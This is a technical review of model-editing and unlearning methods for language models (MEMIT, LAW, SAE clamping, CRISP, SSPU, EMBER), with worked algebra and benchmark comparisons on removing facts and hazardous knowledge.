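Model editors treat the MLP output matrix W as a store that maps keys to values. They use these words a little differently from Geva and colleagues. A key k is now the whole list of neuron activations in the layer at one token, and its value v is the layer's output, v = Wk, leaving out the bias. Suppose that the layer has to store n such associations. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. No matrix W will usually match all of them exactly, so we assume that training found the best compromise, a matrix W₀ that minimises

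‖WK − V‖²

where ‖…‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. Setting the slope to zero gives W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ. This is an idealisation, since training improves the predictions of the whole network and does not fit each layer to a list of values. But it makes editing a matter of simple algebra. The matrix C = KKᵀ records which directions the keys often point in, and researchers can estimate it by running ordinary text through the model.

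To change a fact, an editor needs a key and a new value. The key comes from running the model on a prompt about the fact. For the value, gradient descent searches for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. With the new keys and values in matrices Kₑ and Vₑ, the update Δ that best fits the old and new associations together is

Δ = R Kₑᵀ (C + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹, with R = Vₑ − W₀Kₑ

R is the gap between the outputs we want and the outputs the layer now gives.

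ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), by Kevin Meng and colleagues, edits one fact in one layer, chosen by causal tracing, though researchers dispute whether tracing picks the right layer. MEMIT, from the same group, edits thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers so that no single layer changes drastically. With five layers, the lowest closes a fifth of the gap between the current and target hidden states, the next closes a quarter of what is left, and so on upwards. MEMIT recomputes each layer's keys before editing it, because the edits to lower layers change what it receives.

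Either method can be used for unlearning if the new answer is the special token that marks the end of a text. The model then learns to write nothing after "The mother tongue of David is". *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) treats editing and unlearning as the same optimisation problem with different target answers, a corrected one for editing and a neutral one for unlearning. Wang and colleagues argue that training on the end-of-text token still teaches the model thousands of new associations, which may disturb its existing abilities because its capacity is finite. They wanted to remove the old associations without replacing them.

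### Why exact deletion does not work

Ideally, we would refit the matrix to the associations that remain. Call the keys and values to be removed K_w and V_w, and the remaining ones K₂ and V₂. A direct formula gives the matrix W that minimises ‖WK₂ − V₂‖². But as Wang and colleagues point out, V₂ is unknown, because the values that a layer supposedly learned during training are not recorded anywhere.

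Even with good estimates, refitting might achieve little. The same algebra as before turns the exact deletion into

Δ = −(V_w − W₀K_w) K_wᵀ (C − K_wK_wᵀ)⁻¹

The first bracket is the difference between the values the layer was supposed to learn and the outputs it gives. The obvious estimate of V_w is the current output, W₀K_w, which makes both the bracket and the update zero. The better a layer has learned its facts, the less it changes when we refit it without some of them. Similarly, if ten points lie exactly on a straight line, deleting one does not move the line.

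Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the goal with a trade-off between disturbing the target facts and sparing everything else. Their first version is to minimise

‖ΔK‖² − γ‖ΔK_w‖²

The first term is the side effect on ordinary keys, the second is the disturbance of the target facts, and γ sets the exchange rate between them. This version is hard to balance, because doubling Δ multiplies both terms by four. If γ is small, the best update is no update. Once γ is large enough for some update to push the total below zero, a bigger update is always better, without limit. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* also warns that simply maximising the disturbance has no limit unless something restrains the size of the update. LAW adds such a restraint by fixing the side effect it will tolerate:

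maximise ‖ΔK_w‖², subject to ‖ΔK‖² ≤ β‖K‖²

### Which directions the update favours

In a layer with two neurons, keys have two coordinates. Suppose C is the diagonal matrix diag(100, 1), so the first neuron is very active in ordinary text and the second is not. The fact to be removed has the key k = (1, 1). The simplest updates have the form Δ = udᵀ, where u is an output vector of length 1 and d is a direction in key space. For the key k, such an update adds (d·k)u to the layer's output, so it disturbs the target by (d·k)², the squared length of that change. Its side effect is dᵀCd = 100d₁² + d₂².

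| Direction d | Disturbance of the target | Side effect | Disturbance per unit of side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 101 | 0.04 |
| (0.01, 1) | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The second update disturbs the target about 25 times more than the first per unit of side effect. It barely changes the weights for the first neuron, even though the fact activates both neurons equally, because ordinary text often activates the first one. LAW thus acts mainly along key directions that are rare in ordinary text, and removing a fact whose key lies only in common directions causes more side effects.

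The best direction in this example is (0.01, 1), which is C⁻¹k. The editing formula above gives the same direction for a single fact, since kᵀ(C + kkᵀ)⁻¹ is a multiple of it. So for one fact, LAW and ordinary editing make changes that respond to the same inputs. But ordinary editing pushes the output towards a chosen answer, whereas LAW's formula allows any u, including one that has no effect on later layers.

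The formula has another weakness when there are several target facts, because it adds up the disturbance over all of them without requiring each to change. Suppose C = diag(1, 1) and the target keys are (2, 0) and (0, 1). With d = (1, 0), the total disturbance is 4, all of it on the first fact. Dividing the same side effect equally between the two coordinates gives only 2.5, so the highest-scoring update leaves the second fact intact. In larger problems too, apart from ties, the exact optimum in a single layer puts the whole side-effect allowance into one key direction and leaves intact every fact whose key has no component in that direction.

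### The procedure in practice

To find the key for "ChatGPT is developed by OpenAI", Wang and colleagues feed the model "ChatGPT is developed by" and record the vector that enters the output matrix at the word "by". They estimate C from 100,000 examples of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

LAW starts from MEMIT's update for the end-of-text edit and improves it by optimisation, because random starting points often led to poor solutions. The limit on LAW's side effect, β, is 10% above the measured side effect of MEMIT's update, β₀ (β = 1.1β₀).

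Wang and colleagues edit the model from the lower layers to the higher ones. Before changing each layer, they test the model on all the target facts and drop those it can no longer answer, so that later edits target only the facts that remain.

### Results on GPT2-XL and GPT-J

They tested LAW on GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. They used two standard model-editing datasets, zsRE and CounterFact, which contain about 20,000 facts each. They also built a third, Wiki-Latest, by taking triples from a copy of Wikipedia and having GPT-3.5 turn them into sentences. It contains 332,036 usable facts. They counted a fact as known if the right answer appeared in the model's next ten tokens, and removed only known facts, so accuracy before the edit is 100% by definition. Their "reasoning" score averages three tests: guessing the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), choosing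 a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and answering easy school science questions (ARC Easy).

| GPT2-XL: dataset and number of known facts | Still answered: MEMIT | LAW | Reasoning: unedited | MEMIT | LAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE (1,212) | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.5105 | 0.5130 | 0.5105 |
| CounterFact (3,680) | 19.3% | 10.9% | 0.5105 | 0.4978 | 0.4890 |
| Wiki-Latest (26,896) | 29.7% | 19.3% | 0.5105 | 0.5029 | 0.4832 |

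On zsRE, LAW removes nearly all the facts with no measurable side effects. On Wiki-Latest, about 5,200 facts remain and the reasoning score drops by almost three points. Perplexity on web text rises by about 9%, compared with 6% for MEMIT.

Methods that retrain the model did much worse with so many facts. Training GPT2-XL to make the Wiki-Latest sentences less likely removed all the facts, but the model's perplexity on LAMBADA rose above ten billion. The four other retraining methods in the comparison also badly damaged the model, and only MEMIT and LAW left it usable.

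The paper's results for GPT-J conflict. In the main text, LAW leaves none of the known zsRE facts and 3.1% of the CounterFact ones. In the appendix, it leaves 4.5% and 8.6%. MEMIT leaves 5.5% and 20.6%, so LAW's advantage on zsRE may be as small as one percentage point. On Wiki-Latest, the main text and appendix both give 13.9% for LAW, compared with 25.4% for MEMIT.

### How much of the effect is MEMIT's?

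When Wang and colleagues started the search from small random numbers, with β = 0.2, GPT2-XL still answered 88% of the zsRE facts and 92% of the CounterFact ones. When they started from MEMIT's update with the same β, it answered only 0.08% and 12.6%. They suggest that the random search gets stuck in a local optimum. But for a single layer, this kind of problem has no local optimum worse than the global one, so a search can be slow or stop too early but cannot get stuck. The formula itself may be at fault, because it doesn't reward disturbing every fact or disturbing the output in a way that changes the answer. MEMIT's update already does both.

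Another of their experiments lets us separate the contributions on GPT2-XL:

| Facts still answered after | zsRE | CounterFact | Wiki-Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT alone | 4.6% | 19.3% | 29.7% |
| MEMIT, then LAW's optimisation | 3.2% | 13.5% | 24.0% |
| The same, dropping facts already gone | 0.5% | 10.9% | 19.3% |

MEMIT accounts for most of the removal. LAW's optimisation removes between 1 and 6 percentage points more, and dropping facts between layers removes another 3 to 5. MEMIT could also drop facts between layers, but the comparison does not include that version.

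LAW also allows larger side effects than the MEMIT edit it starts from. Raising this allowance, β, from 1.05 to 1.5 times β₀ cut the surviving CounterFact facts from 12.7% to 6.6%, but it also lowered the reasoning score from 0.491 to 0.460. A stronger MEMIT edit might therefore close part of the gap with LAW.

These results do not support the argument that removing facts is gentler than overwriting them, since LAW scores lower than MEMIT on reasoning for both models on all three datasets. LAW also starts from MEMIT's update, so it includes the overwriting it was meant to avoid and is better described as a stronger version of the end-of-text edit than as an alternative to it.

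### Other wordings, neighbouring facts and arithmetic

DEPN lost most of its effect when the prompt changed. LAW holds up much better. Wang and colleagues asked the models about the same facts in different words:

| Rephrased questions answered | Unedited | MEMIT | LAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, zsRE | 67.9% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 46.3% | 19.6% | 12.7% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 69.7% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
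| GPT-J, CounterFact | 50.6% | 26.2% | 14.9% |

The edit evidently affects more than one phrase. But these questions test only the model's outputs, not whether traces of the facts remain in its inner layers.

The effect on other facts is harder to determine. Wang and colleagues tested the models with prompts similar in form to the target facts but about unrelated knowledge, and scored the overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones from 0 to 1. After the CounterFact edit, the score fell from 0.067 to 0.058 in GPT-J and rose from 0.063 to 0.073 in GPT2-XL. The models showed so little of this knowledge before the edit that the test could hardly have detected damage. On 1,000 other facts from Wikipedia, GPT2-XL's score fell from 0.085 to 0.074 after the Wiki-Latest edit, and editing with MEMIT gave about the same result.

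The arithmetic test, GSM8K, has the same flaw. The unedited models solved so few of its primary-school word problems that the test cannot show whether the edits harmed their arithmetic. GPT2-XL solved 2.1% before editing and between 2.0% and 2.1% after the three edits. GPT-J went from 4.3% to between 3.8% and 3.9%, a change within the margin of error.

### Can knowledge be separated from reasoning?

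Wang and colleagues say these results support their hypothesis that knowledge can be separated from reasoning. They define reasoning as tasks that need no prior knowledge of a subject, such as answering questions about a supplied text or solving mathematical problems. Their main tests fit this definition poorly. ARC Easy consists of science questions, HellaSwag requires common sense, and LAMBADA tests word prediction. The scores show that the edited models still work reasonably well in general, but provide little evidence about their reasoning.

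Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They edited OLMo-2 7B, a more capable open model, without choosing any facts to remove. Using about 20 million tokens of text, they measured which directions the inputs to an MLP matrix usually point in, and how sensitive the model's predictions are to each output direction. The product of these two measurements estimates how much predictions in general depend on a given part of the matrix. They then deleted the parts with the lowest values from two MLP matrices in each of three layers. LAW also targets directions that ordinary text rarely uses, but it is given a list of facts to remove.

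| Ability | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

This supports part of the hypothesis, since logic and reading survived an edit that damaged factual recall. But the edit damaged arithmetic even more. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised such sums, or that exact calculation needs specialised directions that few other tasks use. Either way, "reasoning" seems too broad a category, and removing facts could harm arithmetic while leaving logic intact.

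The edit also affected rare facts much more than common ones. Accuracy hardly changed for frequent relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. We would expect this from the worked example, because an edit that protects ordinary text also protects the facts that often appear in it.

Results for models that handle both images and text are less encouraging. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested several methods that change a model's parameters, and all of them reduced reasoning ability in every part of the benchmark. The paper concludes that such changes "inevitably" disturb reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for a handful of methods, but the results do show that removing knowledge this way doesn't automatically leave reasoning intact.

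### Made-up answers and facts that are not triples

After LAW, a model gives wrong or meaningless answers without indicating that a fact has been removed. The edited GPT2-XL answered "Denmark" when asked about the citizenship of the Norwegian chess player Magnus Carlsen, and "None" when asked which fictional universe the character Mister Miracle belongs to. It completed a sentence about the languages someone speaks with "iban chat". All three count as successes because the right answer is missing. The model edited with MEMIT more often produced the end-of-text token, as intended, but it still answered "Norway" in the Carlsen example.

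Wang and colleagues argue that later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", and that this is a separate problem from removing the knowledge. That is reasonable for trivia, but what the model says after the removal matters more when the purpose is to protect people. Someone who asks a company to delete their address will not be much happier if the model invents another one, and a false statement about a person can also do harm.

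LAW also needs its targets to be written as triples. A triple gives it a prompt that ends just before the answer, and so a single place to read the key. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that removing knowledge contained in plain text would be harder. Novels, instructions for making a weapon and an abusive tone do not divide neatly into triples.

Triples can miss some of the knowledge to be removed, even when the target is a single person. In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) tried to make models forget everything about a given subject, such as the actor Jackie Chan. Removing his birthplace leaves the facts about his films in place, and the researchers argue that updates computed separately for each fact can conflict.

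Their method, CAE, collects facts about the subject from the database Wikidata and adds rephrased versions. It then selects the keys that best represent the collection and looks for a change to the model's internal vector that makes it answer each prompt with something like "unknown". An extra penalty keeps the changed vectors close to one another. The final weight update uses the same formula as MEMIT. They averaged the results over 100 subjects, editing a fresh copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each:

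| Method | Questions about the subject | Questions about related subjects | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 65.6 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 65.4 |

The methods that remove more about the subject also remove more about related subjects, while MMLU scores barely change. A general test therefore can't replace questions about neighbouring facts. CAE also did worse on questions that avoid the subject's name, which suggests that the edit depends partly on the name.

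### Editing methods as unlearning baselines

MEMIT did well in the LAW experiments, which raises the question of whether unlearning needs its own methods. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five editing methods with four common unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They used sentences such as "I don't know" as the new answers, instead of the end-of-text token. The main part of the test covered 40 facts the models had learned in pretraining. The scores below, for Llama-2-7B, measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply.

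| Method | Facts to forget (lower is better) | Other facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the right answers less likely, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on a retain set. AlphaEdit is a version of MEMIT that restricts the update to key directions that ordinary text hardly uses. WISE puts its edits in an added side memory. Both editing methods offer a better balance than any of the unlearning methods, and AlphaEdit does so without a retain set of its own. AlphaEdit was also the most robust of the usable methods to rephrased questions, which raised its forget score only from 0.08 to 0.14.

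The advantage did not hold for knowledge learned in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on invented contracts and then had it forget 20 items about them. AlphaEdit cut the score on the other contracts from 1.00 to 0.25, while gradient difference kept it at 0.80. Li and colleagues suspect that models store knowledge from fine-tuning differently from knowledge learned in pretraining.

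Editing out 40 facts with MEMIT destroyed Llama-2-7B, which is surprising because editing out thousands left GPT2-XL almost unharmed. Li and colleagues blame the number of edits, which they say pushes the weights too far. But Wang and colleagues removed far more facts, so the number of edits can't be the whole explanation. The model, the longer target answers or the settings probably matter too.

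Li and colleagues found a simple remedy. Many questions can share the same refusal, so they joined five questions into one prompt with a single answer, which reduced 80 edits to 16. MEMIT then scored 1.63 on a scale where 2 is perfect and a broken model scores about 1. AlphaEdit scored 1.64, gradient difference 1.60 and DPO 1.12.

The wording of the refusals also matters. When the model wrote a refusal for each question before the edit, mentioning the book or person the question was about, 20 human raters found the replies of both WISE and AlphaEdit more relevant. This addresses made-up answers more directly than LAW does, but a refusal doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. WISE, for example, keeps the original weights alongside its side memory.

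### LAW's ingredients on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of LAW on a model newer than GPT-J. Wang and colleagues tried to adapt MEMIT to Llama-2-7B, but its edit success rate stayed below 75%, compared with over 96% on the GPT models, so they dropped the model. They suspected that the choice of layers, the settings and the text used to estimate C caused the low rate. MEMIT's poor performance on Llama-2-7B is a serious practical obstacle for LAW, which depends on MEMIT for its starting point.

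Later tests of the end-of-text edit suggest that the difficulty is not limited to Llama-2. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, tried to remove 1,000 facts from Llama-3.2-3B and measured the average probability of the original answers:

| Method | CounterFact | zsRE | CounterFact: accuracy on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.1% | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| ROME | 21.9% | 33.7% | 20.5% |
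| MEMIT | 13.8% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4% | 27.7% | 15.7% |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.0% | 25.3% | 12.4% |

MEMIT lowers the average probability of an answer by little more than a third on CounterFact and by an eighth on zsRE. These figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT2-XL, which measure the share of facts answered. But LAW and MEMIT looked almost perfect on zsRE there, and here no method lowers the probability by more than about a quarter without damaging the model's language.

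For small numbers of facts, ZeroUnlearn combines editing with the kind of projection that ProFS uses. It takes the layer's original outputs for the target facts, projects these directions out of the output matrix, and steers the same inputs towards the end-of-text token. Each fact can use up a direction, so the method suits 50 facts better than thousands. For larger sets, such as the 1,000 facts above, Lin and colleagues drop the strict projection and find the update by gradient descent, with a penalty on overlap with the original outputs.

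*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* comes closest to testing LAW's basic idea on a newer model. It includes a "naive" method that maximises the change in the outputs for the target facts while protecting directions used by the retain set. The test used Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on biographies of 200 invented authors, and aimed to make it forget two of them. The overlap between the model's answers and the true ones fell from 0.95 to 0.59, compared with 0.40 for a model never trained on the two authors.

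The paper's own method uses a definite target instead of "as far away as possible". For each fact, it finds the output vector that would make the right answer more likely and moves the layer's output towards the opposite of that vector. The distance to a fixed point can't fall below zero, so the problem has a finite solution, given by a direct formula. The overlap dropped to 0.46, and the model retained slightly more information about the other authors than after the naive edit.

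According to the paper, no permitted update can change the outputs for the target facts if those outputs lie entirely in the protected directions. This limit may also explain why AlphaEdit, which protects key directions in a similar way, removed so little about well-known people in the tests by Han and colleagues.

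## Targeting single weights or sparse features instead of neurons

Because of superposition, zeroing a neuron usually removes parts of several concepts, so researchers have chosen finer targets. Some remove single weights, while others use an auxiliary network to break the model's internal vectors into more specific features and edit those.

### Ablating single weights

Each neuron in BERT-base has 768 outgoing weights, one for each coordinate of the residual stream, and zeroing the neuron cancels the effect of all of them. Sondej, Yang and colleagues tested whether removing individual weights works better in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025). They tried to remove the ability to write Python from a small model, Pythia-14M, while preserving its performance on Wikipedia text. They stripped the comments from the Python examples so that the model would not unlearn English too.

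For neuron ablation, they chose the MLP neurons that were most active on Python and least active on the retain set. For weight ablation, they scored each weight by

score = activation entering the weight × activation on its output side

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on Python code and feeds two output coordinates with values of 3 and 0.1. Its two weights score 6 and 0.2, so we can remove the first and keep the second. The score doesn't depend on the weight's size, so a weight near zero can score highly even though removing it changes almost nothing.

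Sondej and colleagues found that ablating weights worked "dramatically better" than ablating neurons, and concluded that neurons are too coarse a target. But they studied only one skill in a tiny model, and tested most of these components in isolation.

Gradient-based unlearning did better still. The paper's own method, MUDMAN, computes how each weight should change to make the model worse at Python, using a copy of the model that is repeatedly retrained on Python. It applies a change only if the change should also improve performance on the retain set, and it rescales the changes so that unlearning doesn't slow down. After 600 steps of unlearning and 300 of retraining on Python, the loss on Python was 8.51, a perplexity of about 5,000. Without rescaling, it was 4.80, a perplexity of about 120. Gradients have an advantage over the weight score because they account for a weight's effect on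 the final output, not just the activations on either side of it.

### How a sparse autoencoder describes an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an internal vector h as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature i has a vector eᵢ for detecting it and a direction dᵢ for adding it back:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Here zᵢ is the strength of the feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training minimises

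‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second pushes most strengths to zero. No one specifies which concepts the network should find. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) trained an SAE on 120 million tokens of web text. It had about 16,000 features, with around 20 active at a time.

An SAE has separate vectors for detecting and adding a feature, so it can fully remove a feature that projection would only partly remove. In the earlier example, projecting (0,1) out of the vector (5,3) left part of the unwanted second feature behind. An SAE that had learned both features would subtract all of the second one, 3·(1,1), and leave only the first, (2,0).

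Real SAEs are less accurate. When Farrell and colleagues replaced the internal vectors of a Gemma 2 chat model with an SAE's reconstructions, the loss on web text rose by 0.89, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.4. The SAE came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on the base model, but the base model's loss rose almost as much.

### The first test on hazardous knowledge

Farrell and colleagues tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons, using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity stand in for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The benchmark also provides forget and retain texts for biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the forget texts are research papers on subjects such as advanced virology, and the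 retain texts cover general biology.

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing the subject. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest answer was the right one in 42% of the biology questions. They therefore tested unlearning only on questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For Gemma-2B, this left 172 of the 1,273 biology questions. The model still picked the right answer to 39 of these in every order when it was shown the options without the question.

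To find relevant features, they measured how often each feature was active on the forget texts and on Wikipedia. They discarded features that were active on more than about 1% of Wikipedia tokens, then kept those most often active on the forget texts. Whenever a chosen feature was active, they clamped its strength to a fixed value −c:

h′ = h − (z + c)d

Clamping a feature to c = 0 is ordinary ablation, and it did not work. Zeroing a feature that responded to text about natural selection and adaptation left the model with over 99% probability on the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The answer began to change at clamped values between −10 and −15, and at around −20 the model put over 99% probability on a wrong answer. The edit worked for 19 of the 24 orders of the answer options.

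Clamping a feature to a negative value not only removes the feature but also adds something to the vector. In the example above, clamping the second feature to −20 turns (5,3) into (−18,−20). Such a large change might disrupt the model whatever its direction. To check this, Farrell and colleagues used the chosen features to decide when to intervene but pushed the vector in the direction of random features. This was much less effective in Gemma-2-2B, so the direction mattered there, but it worked just as well in the older Gemma-2B.

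Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a common baseline that fine-tunes a model to produce meaningless internal vectors on the forget texts and its usual ones on the retain texts. Clamping 10 to 50 features in Gemma-2-2B removed about as much knowledge as RMU. It did more damage on unrelated questions but raised the loss on web text less. Oddly, a Gemma-2B model edited with RMU chose option A on 62% of questions, compared with 25% before the edit.

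### Clamping only when the topic comes up

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the side effects by intervening less often. They noticed that features are rarely exactly zero, so they applied the clamp only when a feature exceeded a small threshold. In one version, any active biology feature triggers a clamp on a single other feature, labelled as related to refusals.

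This version cut Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on WMDP biology from 58.6% to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for RMU. But accuracy on unrelated subjects also fell, from 57.1% to 53.5%, whereas with RMU it was 58.3%. The edit does not seem to work by making the model refuse, since it clamps the refusal feature to a large negative value, and the model wrote gibberish when Khoriaty and colleagues attacked it with an adversarial prompt.

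*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) presents Dynamic SAE Guardrails, a method that classifies the whole input instead of single tokens. It calculates the share of tokens on which at least one of the chosen features is active. If this share is higher than for 95% of the retain texts, the method clamps the features on every token; otherwise it changes nothing.

The following results for Gemma-2-2B cover only questions that the unedited model answered correctly in every order, so that model would score 100% on both tests. For each method, Muhamed and colleagues chose the settings that removed the most biology knowledge while keeping at least 99% of general knowledge.

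| Method | WMDP biology still correct | General knowledge still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping by Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The improvement over the original clamping is large, and much of it probably comes from choosing better when to intervene. As with ToxEdit, a classifier protects harmless requests from a destructive edit. But the classifier could be a weak point, because surrounding a dangerous question with enough harmless text would lower the share of suspicious tokens.

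Like Neuron Adjust, all these forms of clamping leave the weights unchanged, so they suit only models that users access through a company's servers, as Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge.

### Using features to change the weights

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) makes the change permanent, so the model no longer needs the SAE once training ends. It selects features that are active more often, and much more strongly, on the forget texts than on the retain texts. It then fine-tunes the model to weaken these features on the forget texts while keeping the internal vectors on the retain texts close to the originals. A third term in the loss uses 20 harmless sentences about the topic to preserve fluency.

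| Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP's main advantage here is that it preserves the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, although the model's writing on biological topics still became noticeably less fluent. CRISP's advantage over RMU was smaller on WMDP cybersecurity.

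Two of the features that CRISP selected in Gemma-2-2B had automatically generated labels about flowers and financial crises. But the "flower" feature was also active on text about viral replication, and the "financial crisis" feature on text about poisoning and terrorism. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the labels may have been incomplete or that the SAE may have merged several concepts into one feature. If the SAE did merge them, its features have the same problem as neurons, though perhaps to a lesser degree.

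SSPU (SAE-Guided Subspace Projection Unlearning), by Xu Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, uses features to define subspaces. It ranks them by their average squared strength on the forget texts, requiring the top ones to be much stronger there than on the retain texts. The directions of the top features span a "relevant" subspace, and those of the bottom features an "irrelevant" one. Write U for the matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 spanning the relevant subspace. Fine-tuning then minimises the sum of three terms:

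- ‖h(forget) − c‖², which moves the internal vectors for forget texts towards a random vector c in the irrelevant subspace
- α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖², which keeps the vectors for retain texts close to their original values h₀
- λ‖(I − UUᵀ)(W − W₀)‖², which discourages weight changes outside the relevant subspace

The last term confines the weight changes to the subspace of the unwanted topic. It uses the same kind of projection as ProFS, which removes that subspace instead. The confinement is loose because λ is only 0.0001.

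Xu Wang and colleagues edited the MLP input matrices in three early layers of Gemma-2-2B and tested it on WMDP cybersecurity:

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.6% | 56.8% | 43.8% |
| Steering with one SAE feature | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 39.8% |
| SSPU | 23.9% | 55.6% | 42.1% |

SSPU removes slightly more hazardous knowledge than RMU and preserves arithmetic better. However, it had little room to improve on the hazardous questions, because RMU had already lowered accuracy to within about two points of guessing. The SAE baseline is also weak. It pushed the model along a single feature and destroyed its arithmetic, whereas the conditional forms of clamping hardly affected unrelated questions.

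SSPU was more robust than SAE steering when the researchers hid the questions in stories, role play or hypothetical scenarios. Accuracy stayed at or below 25%, compared with 33–42% for SAE steering. The reason the method works is less clear. Xu Wang and colleagues describe the irrelevant subspace as perpendicular to the unwanted topic, but they construct the two subspaces separately, and nothing in the procedure makes them perpendicular.

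### Editing both MLP matrices

ProFS and LAW change only the MLP output matrix, not the input matrix, which determines when a neuron becomes active. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, June 2026) describes a method that edits both matrices. It finds features without an SAE, using 300 Wikipedia sentences about the unwanted concept and 300 neutral ones.

For each layer, SNMF approximates a matrix A of neuron activations, with one column per token, as A ≈ ZY. Each column of Z is a feature, a pattern over neurons in which only the 1% of neurons that matter most to the feature have nonzero entries. The entries of Y are nonnegative and give the strength of each feature at each token. The method keeps only features that are on average at least twice as strong on tokens found only in the concept sentences as on tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model then describes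 each remaining feature from its most typical tokens, without being given the concept, and a separate prompt checks whether the description matches the concept.

A feature is a pattern over neurons, so the method has to translate it into directions in the residual stream. With kᵢ and vᵢ as the input and output vectors of neuron i, these directions are

f_in = z₁k₁ + z₂k₂ + …

f_out = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

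After scaling both to length 1, the method changes the neurons that belong to the feature:

kᵢ → kᵢ − δ(f_in·kᵢ)f_in

vᵢ → vᵢ − δ(f_out·vᵢ)f_out

The edit changes fewer than 5% of the MLP neurons, and with δ = 1 it is an ordinary projection applied to those neurons. Suslik and colleagues often got better results with δ above 1, which reverses the component instead of removing it. For example, with δ = 4 and f_out = (0,1), an output vector of (1,1) becomes (1,−3). Farrell and colleagues also had to push features below zero, so removing only the detected amount of a feature often seems to be too little.

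Editing only the input matrix usually removed more of the concept than editing only the output matrix. This agrees with the MUDMAN experiments, in which changing the output matrices damaged general performance a lot and contributed little to unlearning. Suslik and colleagues still edit both, because editing only the input matrix leaves the concept in the output vectors.

### What editing the embeddings adds

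Before the first block, a model looks up a vector for each token in its embedding matrix. This vector already carries some meaning, so a model may connect "Hogwarts" with Harry Potter before any MLP layer runs. Suslik and colleagues' second method, EMBER (Embedding Erasure), removes such associations. It similarly splits the embeddings into shared features, each covering 1% of the tokens in the sample, and subtracts the features tied to the concept. It changes at most 174 tokens per concept and can be combined with any method that edits MLP layers.

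They tested it on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which should fall to 25% for questions about the concept and stay high for questions about neighbouring topics.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: concept | Neighbours | Llama-3.1-8B: concept | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% | 92.4% |
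| EMBER alone | 49.4% | 86.4% | 45.8% | 85.4% |
| SNMF | 43.7% | 69.9% | 43.8% | 75.1% |
| SNMF + EMBER | 37.7% | 77.8% | 29.1% | 76.4% |
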